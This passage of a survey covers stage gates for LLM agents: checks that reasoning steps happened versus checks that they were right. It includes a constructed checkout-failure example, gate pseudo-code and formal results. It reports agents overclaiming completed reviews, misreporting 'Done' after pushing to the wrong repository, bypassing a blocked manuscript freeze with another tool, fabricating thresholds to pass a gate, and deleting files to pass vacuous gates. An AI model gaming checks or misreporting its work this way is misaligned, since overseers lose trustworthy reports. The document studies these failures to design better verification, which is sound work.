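# Stage gates for LLM agents: checking that reasoning steps were completed and checking that they were right

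## What a stage gate is, and how complete reasoning differs from correct reasoning

A stage gate is a yes-or-no check that an LLM agent, a large language model that can use software tools, must pass before it moves to the next stage of a task. For example, an agent investigating a fault might have to file its evidence before it can name a cause. Most gates check whether a required step left the expected record, such as a file, a filled field or a logged tool call. They don't check whether the contents are true, so a gate can pass reasoning that is complete but wrong.

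The term "stage gate" comes from product development, where managers review a project at fixed points and decide whether it goes on to the next phase. The V-model from software engineering pairs each design stage with a testing stage of the same scope, and Afoud and Wu (2026) apply this pairing to agents in *VReAct*. In *IACDM*, Moreira (2026) notes that human colleagues can agree to waive a gate, whereas a program outside the model can enforce it on an agent.

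### The agent's loop and the agent's word

An agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and what has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and requests an action such as a search or a command. Ordinary program code carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads on its next turn. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or when an outside limit on steps or cost stops it. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. In this common design, known as ReAct, nothing outside the loop can reject its output. Afoud and Wu point out that the same model chooses the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough.

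Many deployed systems treat a step as done when the agent reports that it is. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes frameworks in which the controlling program accepts this report and starts the next step. One of its examples is an agent framework that DeepSeek released in August 2026. The framework's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

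Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how reliable such a report is. They gave twelve models file-review tasks, all small enough to fit in the model's context, and used the trace to establish which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as touched if the trace contained one distinctive line from it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed a full review anyway, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Runs with a false claim of full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, against 32.4% for runs that touched every file. The researchers used only five scenarios and built them to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They warn against generalising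 the rates to other agent work.

An agent's report can overstate what it achieved even if every step it lists took place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the work never reached the pull request that the user had asked about. An agent can also do the work properly but fail to report it. In one set-up in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the agent had to emit a marker of its progress, and a gate ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* concludes that an agent's report helps with diagnosis but is unsafe to rely on alone when the system's own records can supply the answer.

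There are three separate questions about a stage: whether the agent reports it finished, whether the trace shows it finished, and whether its content is right. *MCAIR* (2026), a method for catching false completion reports, compares the report with the execution. A gate ignores the report and checks the execution, but this doesn't establish whether the content is right.

### What a gate checks

A stage is a required part of the agent's task with a defined start, a defined end and an expected output. A gate is a deterministic check, run as ordinary program code, that decides whether the agent may leave the stage. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, write it as a function for each stage *s*:

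p_s : E → {0, 1}

Here E is the space of observable evidence, such as files on disk, and the value 1 means the stage counts as complete. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) puts the same kind of function in front of individual tool calls. The function takes the tool's name, its arguments and the database state, and returns "allow" or "reject" without calling a model. A gate is enforced if the agent cannot override a rejection, whereas an advisory gate only gives the agent a recommendation.

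A deterministic gate always gives the same verdict on the same input, but Afoud and Wu note that this repeatability does not make the verdict correct.

Most gates perform structural checks, which test the presence, count, type or order of items, or whether a reference points to something real. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives examples from an in-car assistant. One gate lets the agent set a route to a location identifier only if an earlier tool result contained that identifier. Another forces the agent to take the rear window reading if it replies that it cannot check the window but has never tried.

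Substantive correctness is whether the content is true, relevant and validly reasoned, whatever its form. A structural check can come close to testing this and still miss errors. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a model writes prose about structured data and also lists the records and numbers behind each claim. Four gates compare the list with the data. A number that appears in the prose but not in the list goes unchecked, so the stated guarantee covers only "schema-level structural correctness". Huang and colleagues report a cruder case from a search for a security flaw. A gated workflow made the agent produce 25,232 readable source files, but only 19 entered its analysis, and it missed the flaw. The researchers had designed a competing system and tested only one task, so the result illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

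### Gate, judge and guard

Writers on agents use "gate" and "verification" loosely, so this section uses Afoud and Wu's terms to distinguish gates from two related devices, model judges and guards. A model judge is a language model that assesses content a gate cannot decide, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. It can assess relevance and plausibility, but its opinion can be wrong, and every call uses compute. A guard controls the agent's loop without checking correctness, for example by blocking an action the agent has already taken or ending the run after several unreadable replies.

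*Reveree* (2026), a system for diagnosing agents that reverse-engineer software, uses both program logic and a judge. Program logic detects the stages that leave a clear mark in the tool output. The judge assesses stages of pure comprehension, which leave no such mark, and must cite a trace step and a short quotation for every stage it credits.

Labels are a poor guide to which device a system contains. *StateAct* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, describes a "finish gate" that receives the task text, searches the machine for the deliverable and decides whether it meets the request. That description fits a model judge with tools. The effects of guards are also hard to separate from those of gates, because designers tend to install the two together. Afoud and Wu did so in their pilot and say they cannot tell which of the two produced the improvement.

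### A constructed example: the failing checkout service

The following case is invented. At 14:05 the checkout service of an online shop starts to return errors. An agent with access to logs, performance measurements and the history of configuration changes must explain why. It has four stages, each with a gate:

1. Collect evidence. The gate requires at least five entries, each with the identifier of a real log line, measurement or configuration record.
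2. List possible causes. The gate requires at least three different ones.
3. Test each cause. The gate requires a tool call for every cause and a result of "supported" or "ruled out".
4. Conclude. The gate requires a conclusion that names a supported cause and cites an entry from the evidence.

The true cause is a configuration change at 14:02 that cut the service's limit on open database connections from 100 to 10. Requests queue for a connection and time out.

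In run A, the agent collects six log entries and lists three causes: a memory fault in the payment service, an expired licence for a reporting tool that checkout does not use, and a power failure in a data centre that the shop left last year. Only the memory fault was a plausible cause. The agent runs a query for each cause, rules out the licence and the data centre, and marks the memory fault as supported, citing a memory warning from 14:01. The warning is real, but it has appeared every day for a month without any trouble at checkout. The run passes all four gates even though the agent blames the wrong service.

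In run B the agent goes straight to the configuration history and finds the new connection limit. It then finds matching timeouts in the service's log and names the true cause. It never lists alternatives, so the gate on the second stage would block it. If the gate is enforced, the agent has to go back and think of two more causes, which takes time and doesn't improve the diagnosis in this case.

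Huang and colleagues designed their gates to catch skipped steps and fabricated results, but Run A contains neither. Its errors are in how the agent chose its causes and read its evidence, and such errors are common in real failed diagnoses. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 traces of agents diagnosing faults in a benchmark of interconnected services, and classified by hand the 154 wrong diagnoses from one agent framework. In 51.9% of the failures with Qwen and 26.0% of those with Claude Sonnet, the agent made no comparison with a healthy period before the incident. Without that comparison, an agent can mistake an old warning for a clue. The agent relied too heavily on the most prominent anomaly in 32.7% of the Qwen failures and 42.0% of the Sonnet failures.

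Afoud and Wu document a real run in which every step check passed and the chain still went wrong. The question needed four linked lookups. The second returned the wrong navigator, and the third built on that error and returned James Cook. Each answer was non-empty, of the expected type, free of tool errors and present in a retrieved text. (The run exhausted its budget before it gave a final answer, so no false conclusion came out of it.)

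A better gate could have stopped run A. A designer who foresaw the problem could have used ordinary program code to check that the cited warning was absent from the previous week's logs. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue from their own catalogue of gates that requirements which read like judgement calls usually reduce to checks of this kind. They are partly right, since designers do learn to turn some questions of substance into structural checks. But each new check covers a defect that somebody anticipated, and it is hard to see what program would have recognised that the abandoned data centre was never a serious suspect.

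### The four combinations

Completeness and correctness vary separately, which gives four cases:

| | Correct conclusion | Incorrect conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete procedure | The agent tests three serious causes and finds the connection limit. The gates pass. | Run A. The gates pass. |
| Incomplete procedure | Run B. A gate refuses. | The agent reads one memory warning and blames the payment service. A gate refuses. |

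A gate sorts runs by whether their reasoning is complete, while the person who has to repair the service cares whether the answer is correct. How much the gate helps depends on how closely completeness and correctness go together, which has to be measured. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in cloud systems, contains appreciable numbers of both complete runs with wrong answers and incomplete runs with correct ones. However, "complete" there means that the agent gathered the evidence annotators had marked as necessary, not that it passed a gate.

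An incomplete run with a correct answer may be less sound than run B, which found the deciding fact and skipped only a formality. In one *Cloud-OpsBench* case, the agent correctly attributed slow responses to an artificial delay in a product catalogue service. But it inferred the delay from the slowness and never opened the source code, which contained a plainly visible three-second pause. A correct conclusion can also come with a partly wrong explanation. Even when the agents that Lu and colleagues studied named the right service, no combination of framework and model averaged above 0.67 out of 1 for its maps of how the fault had spread between services.

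A false accept occurs when a gate passes work that does not meet the requirement, and a false refusal occurs when it blocks work that does. Passing run A is a false accept if the requirement is three plausible causes and relevant evidence, but not if it is only three causes and a log entry that exists. Blocking run B is not a false refusal, even though its conclusion is right, because the task required three causes and the agent gave only one. A gate that counts numbered lines would make a false refusal if it blocked an agent for setting out three sound causes in a paragraph.

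A false refusal is also easier to notice than a false accept. A false refusal stalls the run, so somebody may look into it. After a false accept, the system records a success and, as Bhardwaj and colleagues observe, nothing signals a problem. Designers sometimes accept more of one error to avoid the other. For example, in *Reason Less, Verify More*, a gate that crashes lets the action through, so that a fault in the gate cannot block good work.

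### Kinds of evidence about gates

Proofs can establish what follows from a gate's logic. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a run cannot count as done without a recorded verdict for every step. They note that the proof shows "a verdict exists, not that the verdict was deserved". Checking whether verdicts are deserved requires measurement. For example, testers can deliberately damage good work and count how often the gate still passes it. This gives a false-accept rate for the kinds of damage they thought of.

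Neither method shows whether gates make agents reason better. To test that, researchers run the same agent with and without a compulsory step and compare the results. For scored traces, graders mark completeness and correctness separately on the same runs. This provides numbers for the four cells of the table, but the scores don't show what a gate would have changed. Comparing gates with model judges, executable tests and human reviewers can show which defects a gate misses and another check finds.

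Records from working projects show what gates rejected in practice, but they usually include no comparison case. Moreira developed a gated method on industrial projects and claims only that this experience shows the method is applicable. The experience cannot show that the method is effective, because every project used it.

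## How gates are specified

A gate compares a recorded value with a condition. A pass means little if the agent can write the value itself, however strict the condition is. Weak and strong specifications therefore differ mainly in who writes the value.

### Who writes the value

The weakest specification is a self-marked criterion, which the agent meets by setting a value to true. Every exit condition in the first implementations of IACDM worked this way. Moreira points out that even if a program outside the model strictly enforces such a condition, it checks only that the value was set, so the agent can pass without doing the work. The criterion may remind an agent of a step it has forgotten, but it doesn't protect against an agent that claims to have done more than it has.

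An artifact criterion requires a named output that exists and is not trivial. For example, IACDM now does not move on until the architecture document is on disk, and it reports the name of the missing file. The agent still writes the file, but the program checks the disk instead of relying on the agent's report. A pass establishes "presence and non-triviality, never quality", in Moreira's words. The easiest way to pass is to write a document with the right headings and nothing useful under them. Moreira argues that doing the work is now easier than faking it, but this is doubtful for documents, since a language model can write a plausible one in seconds. A more certain benefit is that the file remains after the session, so a person can read it later.

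A witness criterion requires that a process other than the agent has recorded an event. In IACDM, a small program watches the test runner and records a passing run, and the agent has no tool that writes to this record. The record establishes that tests ran and passed during the current phase, but an agent could still meet the criterion with tests that check almost nothing. Moreira also concedes that an agent with access to the file system could edit the record directly. Splitting the work across several processes caused another fault, because the program that made the gate decision read the record only at startup and would have missed any test run that passed later. It now rereads the record before every tool call.

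A witness criterion becomes a self-marked one if the agent can set the value in any other way. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the IdeaHorizon team's description of a platform for scientific agents, reports an example. An agent tried to freeze a manuscript, which makes it final on this platform, but the gate blocked the request because a review had called for revisions. The agent then saved the manuscript again with a different tool and set the field "frozen" to true. It noted in the record that the proper tool had "mechanically rejected" the request. The platform now rejects any save that contains this field.

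Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, extends the witness idea from single events to the claims in an agent's answer. Before the run, a trusted party writes a contract that lists the required parts of the answer, the calculations the agent may use, and the entities and dates each part must cover. During the run, trusted code writes a receipt for every tool call. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that gives a value for each part, the receipts behind it and the calculation that produced it. The gate then works through these checks:

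1. The certificate belongs to this task and this trace.
2. No required part of the answer is missing.
3. Every cited receipt exists, comes from a successful call, and covers the right entity and dates.
4. The contract permits the calculation, and repeating it on the recorded data gives the claimed value.

Liu removed checks one at a time and ran the gate on 36 synthetic tasks with planted faults. Without the check for missing parts, the gate accepted all 36 incomplete answers. Without the repeated calculation, it accepted all 36 answers with an altered value. Without the check on entities and dates, it accepted 12 of 36 faulty answers. Removing the check for failed tool calls let none through, because other checks caught the same fault. Liu built the faults to match the checks, so these figures measure what each check contributes, not how often such faults arise.

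In a live trial with one model, the gate allowed no unsupported finishes in 66 runs that started from incomplete evidence, while an existing controller allowed them in 40 of 66. The gate added an average of 0.9 decision turns and 4,653 tokens per run.

An agent is unlikely to pass Liu's gate by writing filler, but the value of a pass still depends on a complete contract and genuine receipts. The gate can repeat only certain calculations, such as sums, rankings and date comparisons. It could not recompute a causal claim such as "The new connection limit caused the timeouts."

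### StateGate: from an instruction to a gate

Huang and colleagues start from a long prompt and ask which of its instructions a program could enforce. Their method, StateGate, turns an instruction into a gate only if it passes four tests:

- **Decidability.** A program can settle mechanically whether the agent complied. Matters of taste and trade-offs fail.
- **Evidence.** Compliance leaves a lasting artifact that the program can inspect. Purely internal reasoning fails, because it leaves nothing on disk.
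- **Timing.** The instruction governs the passage from one stage to another. A one-off requirement within a stage fails.
- **Deletion.** The check carries the whole meaning of the sentence, so the designer can delete it from the prompt. A sentence that also supplies background knowledge fails.

An instruction that fails any of these stays in the prompt, where the model may or may not follow it.

The evidence test excludes much of what makes a diagnosis sound, such as weighing one explanation against another, because that reasoning is internal and produces no artifact. A designer can require the agent to write its reasoning down, but the gate then checks the document rather than the reasoning that led to the conclusion.

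The instruction "consider at least three serious causes" for the checkout service fails on decidability because a program can count causes but has no mechanical test for "serious". If the designer replaces the instruction with a count, it also fails the deletion test. Run A, with its abandoned data centre, shows what an agent can do when it only has to meet the count.

StateGate stores each accepted constraint as a triple ⟨t, e, s⟩, where t is the time of the check, e is the evidence and s is the symbolic form. For the count of causes, the triple would be ⟨end of the listing stage, the file of causes, at least three entries⟩. The symbolic form is one of four primitives:

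| Primitive | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Field value | A field in a given file satisfies a preset condition |
| Legal state | The current state of the run belongs to an allowed set |
| Count | The number of items in a folder or list reaches a threshold |
| Permitted tool | The log shows no call to a tool outside the stage's list |

Huang and colleagues say that any decidable hard constraint reduces to one of these without loss, but they give no proof. Some constraints fit awkwardly, such as the requirement that every citation in one file match a record in another. Another program must compare the two files and record the result before this requirement can be expressed as a field value.

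Gates based on counts are simple to specify, but it is easy to choose a bad one. An earlier version of the IdeaHorizon platform stopped a run if a paper had fewer than five citations of a certain kind. *Research-Native by Construction* reports that an agent could pass this gate by scattering five identifiers through the text, while a short paper with three sound citations would fail.

At run time, StateGate uses a state file, a validator and an orchestrator. The state file keeps the agent's claims about its progress separate from the authoritative state, which only the orchestrator can write. The validator accepts only artifacts on disk as evidence. The orchestrator starts a fresh agent for each stage and gives it only that stage's instructions and tools, so the agent cannot skip ahead. Huang and colleagues insist that the underlying software must be able to withhold tools, because otherwise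 the gate is only an instruction in a prompt. Their generator also damages simulated artifacts and checks that each gate then reports an error, which exposes gates that pass everything.

### The claim that compliance is always one

Huang and colleagues claim to prove that compliance with symbolic constraints is always one. They define compliance as the probability that a single run completes all m required transitions between stages. For instructions left in the prompt, let q_r(C) be the probability that the model acts on instruction r when its context has size C. If these events are independent, then

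φ_sem(C) = q_1(C) × q_2(C) × … × q_m(C)

They assume that each q falls towards zero as the context grows, so the product does as well. For gates they write

φ_sym = (1 − δ)^m

where δ is the probability that a single judgement step fails. If δ is zero, compliance equals one for any context size and any number of gates.

The result depends heavily on setting δ to zero. If δ were 1%, only 82% of runs with 20 gates would comply, and adding gates would lower that share further.

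The formula also has no term for whether the agent satisfies the gates. StateGate stops a run when a stage runs out of retries. A stopped run has not completed its transitions, so it does not comply under the definition above, even if the validator never errs. If the agent satisfies a gate with probability p on each independent attempt and may retry R times, it passes that gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(R+1). With p = 0.8, two retries and five stages, about 96% of runs finish. The probability p may well fall as the context grows, which would bring back the dependence on context that the formula removes.

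A narrower claim does follow from the design: with a faultless validator, every run that reaches the end has passed every gate. This is useful because a prompt cannot guarantee it, but it is a claim only about enforcement. A gate that requires a file of 200 words can enforce that condition whatever the words are, and an agent that has to open the right source code may still misunderstand it. Huang and colleagues accept this limit in their conclusion, writing that StateGate cannot directly improve the "substantive reasoning quality" of the output.

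Their experiment used one task, a security audit of Java software with a hidden way around the login check. They compared four schemes:

| Scheme | Time (min) | Files made readable | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 34.7 | 6 | 6 | No |
| Workflow in LangGraph, a library for organising agents, without artifact gates | 55.1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| LangGraph workflow with gates between stages | 79.8 | 25,232 | 19 | No |
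| StateGate | 66.5 | 178 | 178 | Yes |

In the gated LangGraph scheme, the agent's own report still decided whether the work within a stage was complete.

Huang and colleagues do not name the model they used and report no repeat runs. With one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 2.5%. StateGate also differed from the other schemes in its shortened prompt, its fresh agent for each stage and its tool restrictions, so the result can't be credited to the gates alone. The coverage gate is unlikely to explain the result, because it counts files saved to disk and the run with 25,232 files would presumably have passed it. The gate that requires an evidence file for each step of the diagnosis is a more likely explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately.

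The choice of outcome is another difficulty. Huang and colleagues judged whether the agent had followed the procedure by whether it found the flaw, reasoning that skipping any stage would make it miss the flaw. This assumes that, on this task, an agent finds the flaw if and only if it completes every stage.

### The checkout service as code

The gates for the invented checkout failure could look like this:

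```
gate collect_evidence
  E1  count(distinct ids in evidence) >= 5
  E2  every id in evidence exists in the logs, metrics or config history

gate list_causes
  C1  count(distinct names in causes) >= 3

gate test_causes
  T1  for every cause: the tool log has a successful call tagged with it
  T2  for every cause: result is "supported" or "ruled out"

gate conclude
  D1  conclusion.cause has the result "supported"
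  D2  conclusion.evidence_id is in evidence
```

Run A passes all seven lines. The table shows what each can detect and which of the run's flaws it misses.

| Line | Can detect | Misses in run A |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Too few entries | The evidence omits the change to the connection limit |
| E2 | An invented log line | The memory warning is real but appears every day |
| C1 | Fewer than three causes | The licence and the data centre are padding |
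| T1 | A cause with no query | The queries include no comparison with a healthy day |
| T2 | A missing result | "Supported" is the wrong result for the memory fault |
| D1 | A conclusion at odds with the agent's own results | Those results are wrong |
| D2 | A conclusion without a citation | The cited warning does not support the conclusion |

E2 is a witness criterion, because the monitoring systems wrote the records before the agent started. T1 is weaker than it looks, because the agent chose the tag that links the call to a cause, even though the tool log confirms that the call took place. T2 is a self-marked criterion, and D1 depends on it. The final gate therefore reads the agent's own opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, although it appears to test this directly.

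A designer who knew how such diagnoses tend to fail could add two lines:

```
  E3  evidence includes every config change in the 30 minutes before the first error
  T3  for every cause: the tool log has the same query for an earlier healthy day
```

E3 would block run A, which never recorded the change made at 14:02. T3 would make the agent retrieve an earlier day's logs, where the same memory warning appears. Lu and colleagues found that this kind of comparison was missing in many real failures. Both would put the deciding facts into the agent's context, but the agent could still copy the configuration record into its file and go on blaming the payment service.

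### After a refusal

When a stage fails a StateGate gate, the validator returns a list of what is missing. The orchestrator adds this list to the stage's prompt and runs the stage again. After R retries, it stops the whole run and issues a failure report.

*LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that screens agents' tool calls, was tested with bare denials and with denials that explained which requirement was missing. Across five models, the explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02). Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Most denied actions stayed denied even with an explanation, though some may have broken rules that no retry could satisfy.

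Feedback is most useful when the agent has made an error in form. *Research-Native by Construction* describes an agent that met twelve conditions but added a question number to the name of each, so the program didn't recognize the names and counted zero conditions as met. The platform now gives agents the exact names before they start and lists them again if there is a mismatch. When the problem is in the content, an agent can use the same kind of feedback to work out what to fabricate. Another gate on the platform required a numerical threshold for a historical question that had nothing to measure. The agent made up a rule that a gap of 30 years would weaken the hypothesis and a gap of 20 would refute it.

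Retries also give defective work more chances to pass, as Bhardwaj and colleagues note. If a gate wrongly passes 5% of defective submissions, an agent that submits three different defective versions has about a 14% chance of getting one accepted, assuming independent errors.

Repeated attempts may achieve little. The IdeaHorizon team examined 324 transcripts from an earlier version of its platform, in which failed checks could end a run. It found 87 sequences of failed checks, of which 11 ended in a correction. In the other 76, the check never passed. The transcripts come from the team's own projects and do not show how many refusals were mistaken. In response, the team stopped letting checks end runs, passed their results to a reviewer, and moved the binding rules to the point where an agent saves or freezes a record. Its current platform also refuses to restart a blocked stage unless the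 inputs or the material from other stages have changed. The refusal must list the available options, which are to change the material, change the inputs or ask a person.

If a gate keeps wrongly rejecting a correct step, a hard stop makes the task fail. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes an example from a customer-service benchmark, in which an agent drafted a legitimate change to an order and the verifier rejected it five times, mostly on the grounds that the conversation did not confirm the order's status. The full tool result did confirm it. After the fifth rejection the system reached its retry limit, blocked the change and ended the episode. In a related case, a length limit had cut the verifier's view of the conversation from 20 messages to 8. The agent gave up and replied without making the change, and the system recorded the episode as completed with no block,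 so a false refusal does not always show up as a stalled task.

The opposite policy is to let the work through once the retries run out. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), after a check on actions that change data rejects two proposals, the system carries out the third without checking it. The check can't block the agent indefinitely, and it adds at most two model calls each time. But it is not an enforced gate, because if an agent keeps proposing the same bad action, the system will carry it out on the third attempt.

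Designers must also choose what happens when the gate itself breaks. A gate fails open if a fault lets the work through and fails closed if a fault blocks it. Liu's gate fails closed, so after an internal error the agent has to keep working. Moreira's check on finished code fails open if it finds no testing tools to run. The IdeaHorizon platform does both. If it can't determine whether a blocked stage has new material, it lets the stage start, because an unnecessary run does little harm. If it can't confine the agent's writing to permitted folders, it does not start at all. Choosing the less harmful error in each case seems sensible, but the designer has to know in advance which error that is.

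Tool failures and defective work need different kinds of retry. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery*, a page of guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends waiting longer between attempts when a fault is temporary. Waiting does not help an agent whose evidence is inadequate. The page also advises setting a time limit for each stage and saving each stage's output, so that a failed run can resume from the last completed stage. However, resuming carries forward any work that an earlier gate wrongly accepted, unless something later sends the work back. StateGate, for instance, does not recheck gates that a run has already passed.

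### Verdicts with more than two values

A gate either lets the agent leave a stage or refuses, but a refusal can have several causes that call for different responses. Suppose the log store is offline when line E2 runs. The program can't find the agent's log entries, and a gate with only two verdicts would reject them. An agent that concluded its entries were bad might replace sound evidence with something worse. Moreira's test watcher had a similar defect, since it did not distinguish a failed test run from one it had failed to observe.

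Bhardwaj and colleagues use a third verdict to separate defective work from a broken checker. Either can cause the same symptom, such as a file that the program can't parse, so the verdict depends on whether the file belongs to the agent or the checker. Before the run, the designer declares which files the agent may not alter. If an unreadable file belongs to the agent, it counts as defective work and the agent should try again. If it belongs to the checker, another attempt won't help and somebody has to repair the checker. A missing output counts as defective work, so an agent can't escape a refusal by deleting what the gate was supposed to inspect.

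*Research-Native by Construction* describes a checker for mathematical derivations. The agent proposes one step at a time, and the program tries to confirm it by symbolic algebra. If the algebra doesn't settle it, the program evaluates the step at randomly chosen numbers. The result is "verified", "numerically supported", "inconclusive" or "failed". Numerical support is weaker than verification because two different formulas may agree at every point tried. An inconclusive result means that the program could not decide, which may be due to the limits of its algebra rather than an error in the step. The IdeaHorizon team warns that treating "inconclusive" as "failed" makes the model overturn correct steps. For one 20-step derivation from statistical physics, the log contained 15 verified results, 19 numerically supported ones and one failure, which the agent corrected.

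*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical answers from financial agents one of three verdicts: accept, reject or abstain. A language model first extracts the figures behind an answer, each with a supporting quotation and details such as its period and unit. A program discards any quotation that does not appear in the source or does not contain the figure. Deterministic checks then cover dates, sources, comparability, arithmetic and the choice of formula. FinVerify accepts only if every applicable check passes, and rejects only if a check establishes a violation. It abstains if the evidence is insufficient for either verdict. The quotation check does not prevent the model from attaching the wrong period or unit to a genuine quotation.

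Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on 357 answers, of which 190 were wrong. It accepted 21 of the wrong answers, rejected 135 and abstained on 34. It did less well on the 167 correct answers, accepting 69, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33. A rejection is supposed to mean that the program has proved a violation, but the proof can be wrong if the extracted figures or the rules are wrong. Guan and colleagues also derived their error categories from the same 190 wrong answers, which probably inflates the result.

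FinVerify did much better where it could recompute answers from official company filings. It abstained on only 4 of 600 such answers, accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 correct ones. Abstaining keeps missing evidence from counting as an error, but leaves the case for a person or another check to settle.

Other designers keep the gate's verdict simple and record the remaining distinctions elsewhere. Liu's gate returns only "complete" or "continue", with codes that explain a refusal. A separate controller decides whether the agent is stuck, because an agent that fails a check may still be able to recover. In Nguyen and Tran's *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026), agents propose completion, and a verifier that cannot alter the work decides whether to admit it. The verifier refuses work if checks were skipped, evidence is weak or information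 is outdated. The system records blocked work separately from failed work, and recovered work must pass the gate again. Their records contain no real rollback, so it is still unknown whether that recovery path works.

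## What can be proved about a gate

Most of the formal results about gates come from Bhardwaj and colleagues. Their proofs are about the program that runs the agent, and show what must have happened before it counts a step as done.

### A passing verdict for every step

Bhardwaj and colleagues build their system from units they call bounded loops. Each has a worker (here the agent), a gate, and a budget that limits the number of attempts. The gate must be independent of the worker in three ways: it is a separate program, it does not read the worker's account of what it did, and its code sits in files that the worker cannot change. A single attempt runs like this:

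1. The worker changes files in its workspace.
2. The controlling program confirms that the protected files are intact, and ends the run if they are not.
3. The gate reads the workspace and returns a verdict.
4. The program adds the verdict to a log.
5. If the verdict is a pass, the step is done. If it is a rejection, the worker tries again until its attempts run out.

The soundness theorem covers runs made of many such steps. If a run ends as done, the log contains a passing verdict for every step, and no worker's claim to have finished affected the decision. The proof starts with a single step. Only one line of the procedure can return "done", and only if the gate's verdict was a pass, which an earlier line has already written to the log. No condition in the procedure reads the worker's account of its work. A run counts as done only if every step does, so the result for one step extends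 to the whole run.

This guarantee is about enforcement, like the part of Huang and colleagues' compliance claim that holds up. Bhardwaj and colleagues concede that the verdict may be undeserved. The gate also ignores the worker's report but reads the worker's files, so a worker can write a claim into a file and have the gate accept it. In addition, the theorem requires only that a passing verdict exist somewhere in the log. If a later step edits an earlier step's file, the log still shows a genuine pass, but for a version of the file that no longer exists.

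Anyone with the folder from a run can check the log without running anything again. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain. The chain doesn't protect the last entry, which contains the final verdict, because no later entry carries its fingerprint. Somebody who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every fingerprint, so the protection depends on keeping a copy of the last fingerprint where that person can't change it. Bhardwaj and colleagues admit that their software did not write the chain for four releases, although their theorem about it was correct.

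They also prove that a run stops, provided that each attempt finishes and nobody has to wait for a person's approval. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a failed step can send work back to an earlier one and restore its attempts. If step *v* allows m_v attempts and the run allows R rounds of such repair, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of all m_v)

Four stages with three attempts each and two rounds of repair (R = 2) can take at most 36 attempts. The proof requires R to be a single limit for the whole run that never resets. It shows that the run will stop, but not that the agent will make progress. In one of the paper's loops, a missing setting kept the agent from starting properly, so it returned nothing. The loop used up its budget and stopped, as the proof guarantees, and the log looked the same as if the agent had tried and failed.

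### Gates that pass when there is nothing to check

A gate is vacuous if its condition holds when the worker's files are absent or empty. The term comes from model checking, a way of verifying designs mathematically, where a specification can hold simply because the situation it describes never arises. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that for any vacuous gate, some worker passes on its first attempt without doing the job. This worker deletes its own file, which it is allowed to change. The gate's condition then holds, and the log records a real pass.

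They found this defect in a gate they had shipped. The task was to repair accounts that did not balance. The gate required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and there are no transactions to categorize. The prompt included an instruction not to delete rows, but no check enforced it.

Another of their gates was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from a file of known reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear, and checked each citation that matched the pattern against the file. It passed a document citing the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100". The reporter was not in the file, so the citation didn't match the pattern and the gate never checked it. Invented citations are more likely than real ones to name an unlisted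 reporter, so the gate is more likely to skip them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the two cases as the same defect, but the citation checker fits their definition only loosely. The document was full of text, and only the list of citations to examine was empty, so the document would have passed a check that it wasn't empty. The gate needed a way to find citations without relying on its list of known reporters.

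Reviewers miss vacuous gates because every line correctly states the requirement. But a gate that requires something of every item passes when there are no items, because any statement about every member of an empty collection is true. Automated tests have the same weakness. If there are no items, a test that checks items inside a loop passes without checking anything, and so does a test that collects the bad items and confirms that it found none. Bhardwaj and colleagues' first scanner for vacuous tests caught only the first kind.

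The remedy is an existence obligation, which requires the gate to confirm that there is something to check before it runs any other check. For the accounts, Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded the identifiers of the original transactions and made the gate confirm that none were missing. This is stronger than requiring a non-empty ledger, because it also catches an agent that deletes only the rows that would fail the check.

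In the invented checkout gates, line C1 is an existence obligation that requires at least three causes when the agent leaves the listing stage. Lines T1 and T2, in the next stage, apply to "every cause". If the agent can still edit its list, it can pass C1 with three causes, delete two, and test only the memory fault. T1, T2 and the final gate will then all pass. To prevent this, the designer has to repeat the count in the testing stage or freeze the list after the listing stage.

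Someone has to set the minimum that an existence obligation requires, and if it is too high, the gate refuses good work. Reference data can cause the same problem, because a real court case may be missing from the list. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat such lists as incomplete and let a gate reject only what it can positively contradict, which lets some fabrications through. An existence obligation also does little to catch a hollow artifact, such as a contract that has kept its headings but lost its clauses, unless the gate checks for text under each heading.

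Passing an empty file can be correct. If the only requirement is that the file contain no passwords, an empty file meets it. The theorem's claim that the worker that deletes the contents satisfies no part of the task's purpose is true only if the task also required the file to contain something.

### Gates that take their answer from the agent

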